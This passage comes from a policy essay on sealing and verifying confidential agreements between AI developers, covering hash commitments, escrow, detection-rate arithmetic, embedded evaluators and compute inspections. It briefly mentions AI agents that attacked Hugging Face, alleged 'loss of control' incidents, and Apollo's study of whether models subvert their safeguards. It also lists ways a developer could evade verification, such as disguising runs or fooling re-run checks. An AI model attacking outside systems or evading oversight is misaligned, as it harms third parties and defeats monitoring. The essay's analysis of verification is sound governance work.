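| 3 | H12, which A supplies, and H34 | H1234 |
| 4 | H1234 and H5678, which A supplies | The top code, if clause 3 is genuine |

The three 32-byte hashes take up 96 bytes. The other seven clauses stay secret only if each has its own random value. Otherwise an outsider who received H4 could try to guess clause 4, just as the rival guessed the start date.

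Philippe and his co-authors designed a tree of this kind for North Korea, which might be unwilling to hand over a list of its nuclear sites while talks could still collapse. They divided the map into 151,200 points and gave each a place in the tree, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites. North Korea would publish the top code first, then reveal sites one at a time as negotiations and inspections progressed. Proving one entry would take 18 hashes, or 576 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the same technique among its tools for governments and notes that a party has to commit to its full account at the start.

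The tree includes empty places too, so North Korea could also prove that it had *not* declared a site. A and B could do the same with a standard form that has fixed slots for exit conditions, private definitions and payments. If the payments slot contained the word "none", opening it would address a suspicion about payments without exposing anything else. However, a payment could still be disguised as a clause about renting computing power in a different slot. A revealed clause can also mislead if a hidden one modifies it, so someone outside the two companies should read the whole contract before the companies reveal parts of it.

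### How AI developers have used hash commitments

Anthropic already publishes hash commitments for software flaws, though not for agreements. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) claimed that the company's new model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. More than 99% of all the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the evidence would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of the reports and attack programs "to hold ourselves accountable", and promised to reveal each document within 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

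The practice has grown into a public ledger with 7,349 entries as of 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). The rules in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) would suit agreements well. The company never removes a hash, withdrawn and duplicate entries stay visible, and an edited report gets a new hash and entry. It also specifies the file's exact format, including the order of the fields and the absence of spaces, so that anyone can reproduce the hash.

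Two features of the ledger would need to change for a contract. Its "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash. This matters little for a software flaw but a great deal when the dispute is about what two companies had agreed before an announcement. The hashed fields also include no separate random value. Without one, someone could guess the text of a short contract in standard wording, although the technical details of a vulnerability are probably too varied to guess.

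The cryptography is well established, but no AI developer is known to have sealed an agreement with a rival in this way, or to have deposited one with a third party for later release.

### Sealing several texts and revealing the convenient one

A dishonest pair could seal two contracts on 24 February, one with an exit condition and one without. If A releases its model early, they reveal the contract that allowed it. If both companies wait, they reveal the stricter one and take credit for their restraint. Either contract would match its code and carry a genuine timestamp. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no terms would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contracts, which software could produce and seal in seconds.

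The trick works only if nobody knows which code belongs to the announcement, so printing a single code in the public statement of 1 March prevents its simplest version. The companies could still claim in April that they had replaced that contract in March, and produce another timestamped text to support the claim.

A numbered public log makes it harder to hide a later change to an agreement. Every agreement and amendment gets the next number, and the companies declare in advance that any text outside the log does not bind them. Each entry's code also depends on the previous entry's code, so deleting entry 14 would change every later code. If A and B amend their contract on 10 April, entry 15 shows that something changed that day without revealing the new terms. With such a log, readers in 2023 would have known that Microsoft and OpenAI had changed their contract, but not that the change concerned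 AGI.

Even a simple list can show readers that someone has committed to more than one text. The Ramanujan Machine, which runs a mathematics challenge, publishes a table of submitters, their SHA-256 codes and submission times. One name appears beside two codes. There may be an innocent reason, such as a correction or a solution to a different problem, but readers know to ask about both texts.

A company that runs its own log could show different versions to different people. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a ledger for AI agents that handle confidential data. The ledger numbers the disclosures sent to the system's provider and accepts a new entry only after a quorum of machines confirms it. Several independent organisations could similarly confirm each entry about A and B, so that no single organisation could quietly drop it.

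A log can also reveal more than the companies want. If A and B both add an entry on the same Tuesday, their competitors will guess that they have agreed on something. The two could avoid this by adding an entry every week, usually just "no new terms", and opening all the entries on a set date.

### What a matching code leaves unproved

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash does not show what is in the files, which "could be empty". Before 1 July, outsiders know only that A and B have fixed some text. After that date they know what it says, but not whether it is the whole agreement. A and B might also have a second, secret contract, or an oral understanding like the one in the Plavix case.

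Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to solve the same problem. If the United States detected suspicious activity at an undeclared site, inspectors could visit it. Nothing comparable exists for a private understanding between two chief executives.

A matching code is not evidence that the companies kept their promises. Checking that is a separate task, but hashing can help with it. For instance, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* using hashes to fix a record of the data that enters and leaves a data centre.

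The code also cannot make anyone reveal the text. If both companies refuse on 1 July, or lose *r*, outsiders have only 64 meaningless characters and good reason to be suspicious. If only A refuses, B can still publish the file and prove that it is genuine, unless a confidentiality clause forbids it. This gives each company some protection against the other lying about the terms.

For the same reason, some parties will never use the method, which requires a signed text that both sides keep. Robert Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's letter about the Jupiter missiles because such a document might one day become public.

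The binding property may also weaken. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function. AI models are now helping find new attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, neither of which affects systems in use. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* adds that follow-up work produced an attack on SHA-1.

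This hardly threatens a contract that A and B seal for four months with a current hash function. To cheat, they would need to have both matching texts before they published the code, so a method discovered in 2030 for creating such pairs would not let them replace the text behind a code from 2026. For that, they would need to find a second text that matches an existing code, which is much harder. For an annex that stays secret for decades, the parties could use two unrelated hash functions at once and reseal the file if either began to look weak.

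### Depositing the text with someone else

The older and simpler alternative is to give the signed text to a notary, a law firm or a regulator, with instructions to release it on 1 July or when a stated event occurs. The custodian can confirm the date and the signatures, and can answer questions about the text before its release. This method also requires no mathematics, which matters if the agreement must be proved to a legislature or a jury.

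Release then depends on the custodian. A law firm acts for its clients, so if A and B both tell it in June to keep the envelope shut, it will probably obey. The instruction to open it therefore has to be irrevocable, and somebody outside the two companies needs the right to enforce it. A regulator with a legal duty to publish would be more reliable, but the parties might have to wait for a legislature to create that duty. If release depends on an event, the custodian must also decide whether the event has happened. This is easy to judge for a condition such as "if either company launches a model before 1 June", but "if either company acts in bad faith" would lead to an argument while the envelope stayed shut.

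| Problem | Hash commitment | Deposit with a third party |
|---|---|---|
| The parties rewrite the text | Solves it, with a trusted timestamp | Solves it if the custodian is honest |
| Someone leaks the text early | Adds no new reader | Adds a reader who could leak it |
| The parties refuse to release the text | Does not help | Solves it if they cannot cancel the instruction |
| The public needs to see only one clause | Solves it with a hash tree | The custodian can quote the clause, but the public has to trust the quotation |
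| The parties prepare several contradictory texts | Helps if they print one code and use a public log | Helps if the custodian reports how many texts it holds |
| The parties have a second agreement elsewhere | Does not help | Does not help |

Encryption can do part of the custodian's job. The parties can encrypt the text so that the key becomes available only on a set date, when a group of independent computer operators jointly produces it. Neither company can then block the release. But the release can only be tied to a date, not to an event, and enough of the operators must still be active and honest on that date.

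For most agreements, using both methods would be better than using either alone. A and B would publish the code themselves and give the custodian the signed file and the random value. The custodian could then release the text even if A and B objected, and anyone could check that it was the text sealed in February. If A and B feared a leak, they could encrypt the file and split the key among three custodians so that any two could open it together.

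## Checking whether the parties keep a confidential agreement

A hash can prove in July what A and B promised in February, but it can't show whether A stopped training in March. The evidence of whether A stopped is in computer logs, schedules and people's memories, and how much of it outsiders see depends on what the companies promised.

### What each promise leaves to observe

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What only inside access shows | An easy way to cheat |
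|---|---|---|---|
| No release before a set date | A public launch, on the day | Use by staff or a few favoured customers | Give the model to selected customers under another name |
| A pause in training | Almost nothing | Job logs and saved versions of the model | Call the run a test |
| A limit on computing power | A rough ceiling, from chip purchases and power supply | The chip-hours that each run used | Split one run into several, or rent chips elsewhere |
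| A safety test before release | A report, if the company publishes one | Raw results, and whether the company tested the model it released | Test a weaker version |
| A duty to report incidents | Incidents with an outside victim | Incidents that stayed on the company's own systems | Record the incident as a software bug |

A training pause is very hard to observe while it lasts, but the next model may reveal a violation. If A's June release can describe events of late April without looking them up, A trained something during the pause. Anyone can run this check. A could defeat it by leaving recent documents out of the training data, or attribute the result to a small update that the contract allowed.

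Incident reports are harder to check because outsiders don't know how many there should be. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was an outside company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Nobody without access to OpenAI's records can tell whether that figure is too high or too low.

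### How likely detection has to be

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every breach, as long as a company expects to earn less by cheating than by complying. Suppose A earns C per period while both companies keep the agreement. If A cheats, it earns D per period until B finds out, after which the agreement collapses and A earns P per period. Let *q* be the chance that B finds out in any one period, and *d* the discount factor, the value today of earning 1 next period.

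Keeping the agreement indefinitely is worth C + *d*C + *d*²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − *d*). Cheating until caught is worth V, where

V = D + *d*[*q*P/(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)V]

The part in brackets covers the next period, when B has either found out or not. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when C/(1 − *d*) ≥ V, which simplifies to

*q* ≥ (D − C)(1 − *d*) / (*d*(C − P))

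With C = 3, D = 5, P = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the chance of detection per period must be at least 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 11%. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the base case | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Cheating earns 10 instead of 5 | 39% |
| The collapse leaves A with 2 instead of 1 | 22% |
| The discount factor is 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 43% |
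| A must also pay B 20 when caught | 6% |
| B wrongly accuses an honest A in 5% of periods, ending the agreement | 21% |

With an 11% chance of detection per period, cheating would take nine periods to catch on average. The threat still works because A values the many later periods it would lose. The formula therefore makes a short promise look easier to enforce than it is. In the last two weeks of a three-month delay with a fixed end, A has little left to lose except B's willingness to make another deal.

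The discount factor may be the weakest point for AI. If A's executives believe that whoever leads next year will stay ahead for good, they will care little about cooperation after that. At *d* = 0.4 the formula gives 150%, so no amount of monitoring would be enough without a larger penalty.

False accusations make honesty less rewarding, so an oversensitive monitor can do harm. A contract should therefore let the accused developer respond before the other withdraws.

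### What rivals, auditors and the public add

Suppose each period is a quarter, and B has a 5% chance per quarter of noticing a breach on its own, for instance by hiring one of A's engineers. An auditor has an 8% chance, and journalists and other outsiders have a 2% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.98, or about 14%. Without the auditor, that chance falls to about 7%, below the 11% that the base case requires.

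Rivals sometimes have better information than outsiders assume. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from Elon Musk's company, which can presumably see how much power Anthropic uses. But if B discovers cheating, it might tell no one and quietly start cheating too. The public, unaware of the agreement, would then lose its protection.

An auditor's 8% counts toward *q* only if the auditor may tell B. If the contract lets the auditor report a breach only to A's own board, the audit adds nothing to *q* unless the board acts. The public can punish A only for breaking terms it has read. If A breaks a term that appears only in the private contract, even a well-informed journalist may see nothing worth reporting.

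### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to embed evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to keep this promise, though both companies choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

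The limit on privileged information could matter for a confidential agreement because a lawyer's memo explaining what the agreement's exit condition means is probably privileged, even though a signed contract with a rival normally is not.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than METR. The company is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level for now, reviewing one chapter of a risk report.

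OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally. The terms differ a good deal:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions, which include whether training encourages models to subvert their safeguards.
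- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a scope narrower than METR had proposed.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. That restriction would severely weaken a check on whether a developer is keeping a promise to slow down, since such a promise mostly concerns models that nobody outside the company has seen.

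Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replied to similar criticism that no standards for embedded evaluators exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Both of OpenAI's points are fair, but Altman did not define "employee-like access" in September, when the lack of a standard left him free to do so.

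The money is less of a problem than the appointments. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for an earlier study of the company's research, though it accepted free use of Claude. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

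An unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back. Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. However, a bank cannot choose its supervisor or let the engagement lapse. If two developers have a pacing agreement, each could appoint the evaluator at the other's offices. This would give the evaluator a reason to investigate thoroughly, though it would make the host more anxious about trade secrets.

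### What access has shown so far

METR's earlier study, which ran inside Anthropic from August to October, is the best evidence of what an outsider can learn and share. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the work was separate from the September pledge. No risk assessment from the embedded team that began in October is publicly known.

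METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public saw the conclusion but little of the support for it. METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe the omitted material in a table. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That argument is reasonable, and it would apply equally to most of the evidence that a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

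METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August with redactions. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public text said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and Anthropic added there that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of both versions could tell that the public sentence, though not false, sounded more certain than Anthropic was. Someone with access to a private contract could check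 a public promise against it in the same way.

The same study shows that a developer's pace of progress is hard to measure, even with inside access. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised a rival to slow its progress by a quarter, from 1.9 times the earlier rate to about 1.4, an evaluator with this data could not reliably have told whether it had kept the promise. A promise to stop a named training run, or to wait a set number of days between models, would be far easier to check.

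Access is also of limited use if reviewers don't have time to read the material. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI. There was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered much worse than human researchers'.

None of the published terms is known to give an evaluator access to a developer's agreements with its rivals. An evaluator who hasn't seen the private terms can test only the public promise. Suppose A and B announce that they will release nothing before 1 June, and their private contract also forbids training above a certain size. A starts a large run in April. The evaluator at A sees the run in the job logs but doesn't know it is a breach, and has no reason to mention it because A has announced only a delay in releases.

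METR now has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a shared evaluator is possible. If two developers gave METR the text of their agreement, METR could tell each one only whether the other was complying, without revealing the other's training schedule. The companies would need legal advice first, because a go-between that passes commercial plans between competitors can help them form a cartel.

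### Employees who know

An employee may be the only person who can tell that a training run violates a private term. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but not certain to work, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about a secret run and each has a 0.5% chance per quarter of reporting it, there is a 22% chance that someone will report it that quarter, twice what the base case needs. With ten people, the chance is 5%.

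Confidentiality contracts can reduce that 0.5% to almost zero. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the terms became public. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's more recent firings show the danger of relying on self-policing. Koch's organisation helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but employees deciding whether to speak will still notice the firings.

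American law protects only some of these employees. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of that law. Federal trade-secret law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Breaking a contract with a competitor is usually not a crime and usually poses no catastrophic danger, so an employee who reports that A has secretly resumed training may be unprotected, unless A's public statements made the secrecy deceptive. Another federal law, passed in 2020, protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations, so an engineer who reports the agreement as a cartel might be safer than one who reports that his employer is breaking it.

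A and B could fix much of this in their contract. Each would permit its staff to report suspected breaches to a named auditor, promise not to retaliate, and disclose the agreement's existence to staff who need to know. Disclosure is the hardest part because each additional person told could leak the secret.

OpenAI's current rules for evaluators would discourage such reports. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story, says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also may not publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The confirmation rule guards against gossip, but the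 duty to tell OpenAI about an unexpected caller is harder to defend because it exposes the person an evaluator would most want to hear from. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

### Checking training and computing power

Researchers have developed technical methods for verifying agreements between governments, and many of them could also work between companies. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector must confirm that the computing a party declares was what the party claims, and rule out undeclared computing. They describe six largely independent ways to do both for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

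| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they ran | Some versions are common, but security problems remain |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs new analysis methods and hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total activity from signs such as power use, and inspectors re-run some of the declared work | Needs sensors, trusted computers and better tests |
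| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Usable soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Usable soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | In use for other treaties |

The sensor method works by accounting for chip-hours. Suppose A has 10,000 chips and promises that for 90 days it will run no training job above 4 million chip-hours. Its chips can supply 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours in that time. If an inspector confirms that at least 17.6 million of these, about 81%, went to permitted work or were idle, at most 4 million remain. That is too few for a forbidden run, so the inspector does not need to know how they were used.

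The inspector can check the declared work by re-running small samples and comparing the results. If A has disguised a forbidden run of 4 million chip-hours as ordinary work, a sample drawn at random from all the chip-hours has an 18.5% chance of landing on it. One sample per quarter would therefore give a higher chance of detection than the 11% in the base case, and five would raise it to 64% (1 − 0.815⁵). These figures assume that re-running a fake always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem, because a cheat might design code and data to fool the check. The inspector also needs a computer that both sides trust not to leak A's secrets, and no such computer has been built yet.

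*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a cruder approach that suits a training pause. Inspectors would limit the data that can pass between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because that takes little outside communication, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but not the company's code, and the approach would probably require only minor changes to existing technology. It would help distinguish data centres used for training from those used to serve customers, which look identical from outside. It is less useful against reinforcement learning, which resembles normal service because it uses much of its computing power to generate answers.

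The paper also discusses a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and could be fitted to existing chips. For safety tests, protected areas inside a chip could show that the tested model is the deployed one without revealing the model to either side. Most of the paper's methods need years of research, but physical inspections could start immediately. Greater access can often make up for missing technology.

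These methods show only whether a developer followed a technical rule. A training run can stay below 4 million chip-hours and still produce a dangerous model, especially as training becomes more efficient. The methods also won't show that A and B privately agreed to exclude reinforcement learning from the count, unless the inspector has the contract.

### Companies compared with states

Both papers focus mainly on governments determined to cheat, which can build secret facilities, silence witnesses and attack the monitoring equipment. A company can do much less of this. A developer would struggle to hide a new data centre with thousands of chips from its suppliers, its electricity company and its auditors. It could more easily rent chips abroad through an intermediary, but that would still leave billing records. Employees can leave for a competitor, and courts in the same country can enforce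 a contract and order the parties to produce records. Methods too weak to verify an agreement between the United States and China might therefore be good enough for one between AI developers.

Companies also lack some of the tools that states have. A developer that gathered evidence without its rival's consent, as intelligence agencies can, would be committing industrial espionage. Competitors that exchanged detailed schedules, as governments can under a treaty, would risk an antitrust suit. The information from an inspection is also more valuable to the inspecting party. Knowing how many warheads Russia has does not help the United States build a better warhead, but a developer that learns how its rival trains models can copy the method within weeks.

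Companies have less at stake than states in one respect, since neither A nor B can invade the other. They can therefore accept an 11% chance of detection more easily than a state that fears for its survival, but they can also abandon an agreement more easily.

### How well companies have kept earlier promises

Public commitments give a rough idea of how developers behave when nobody enforces a promise. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the companies had made to the White House, starting in July 2023. They used a detailed rubric and gave points for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

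EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary source, breaks down the results. The seven companies that signed first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 45%. Companies did best on sharing safety research, at 71%, and scored 62% on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. On third-party reporting, which covers ways for outsiders to report flaws, they averaged 34%, and half scored zero. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights.

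The design can't distinguish a broken promise from undisclosed efforts to keep it. A company with excellent security for its weights would score zero if it never described its methods, while a flattering public account of mediocre security would earn points. Companies have good reasons to say little about security, so the 17% probably understates what they do. The second group's lower scores may also partly reflect thinner public documentation. Still, the study shows that outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had promised.

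Outsiders could not begin such an exercise for a confidential agreement, because they would have no text to base the rubric on. Newer assessments of OpenAI's September pledge, including those by Mowshowitz and Mother Jones, were possible only because Altman had made the promise in public and the evaluators published their terms.

### The promises now under test

Four current arrangements will produce more evidence over the next few months.

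| Arrangement | Who checks | What the public gets | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire, their boards, and a government task force | An announced process for internal controls | None |
| Paris call | Unclear | A directory of non-sensitive test results, if it starts | None announced |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general; an emergency agency receives incident reports | Safety frameworks, reports on new models and yearly incident summaries | Fines |
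| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office and the attorney general | Safety frameworks and yearly reports | Fines |

The Accord has the nearest deadlines, 31 December for hiring auditors and 31 January for internal standards. By 31 December each company is also to form an internal team and announce a process for internal controls that keep models from using systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force and that missing a deadline carries no penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that when the companies signed the framework, the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

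The December milestone may be easy to meet but hard to interpret. OpenAI says its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Transluce's six weeks end around the middle of January and Apollo's four months end in the spring, so on 31 December OpenAI could cite outside assessors who had not finished their work. It is also unclear whether Transluce, which OpenAI isn't paying, would count as "hired". A more informative milestone would require each company to name its auditor, publish the auditor's terms of access and set a date for the first report.

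The announced milestones don't require the companies to publish what the auditors find. An auditor hired to monitor model safety would also have no obvious reason to ask whether the company has a pacing agreement with a rival. The White House could have each auditor ask for all agreements with other developers that affect safety or release dates, and the agreements would not have to be published.

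The Paris call of 9 November is even vaguer. According to BetaKit, companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce this. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or sanctions, but mentioned a public directory for non-sensitive test results. If the developers decide which results are sensitive, the directory will tend to contain the reassuring ones. The two outlets also disagree about the number of companies, as one reports ten and the other seven. Companies that signed without joining the meeting, or joined later, could explain the difference. Publishing a dated list of signatories would be a modest first test of their openness.

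State laws have more force but cover less. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. The office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. Large developers must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, which covers some conduct that customers could not observe. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

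Neither law appears to require an outside audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 instead requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, so a developer can satisfy that part of the law by accurately describing an assessment too narrow to find much. Even under a strict audit law, auditors would check a company against its published framework and the statute. They could check it against a private contract only if the legislature gave them the right to see the contract.
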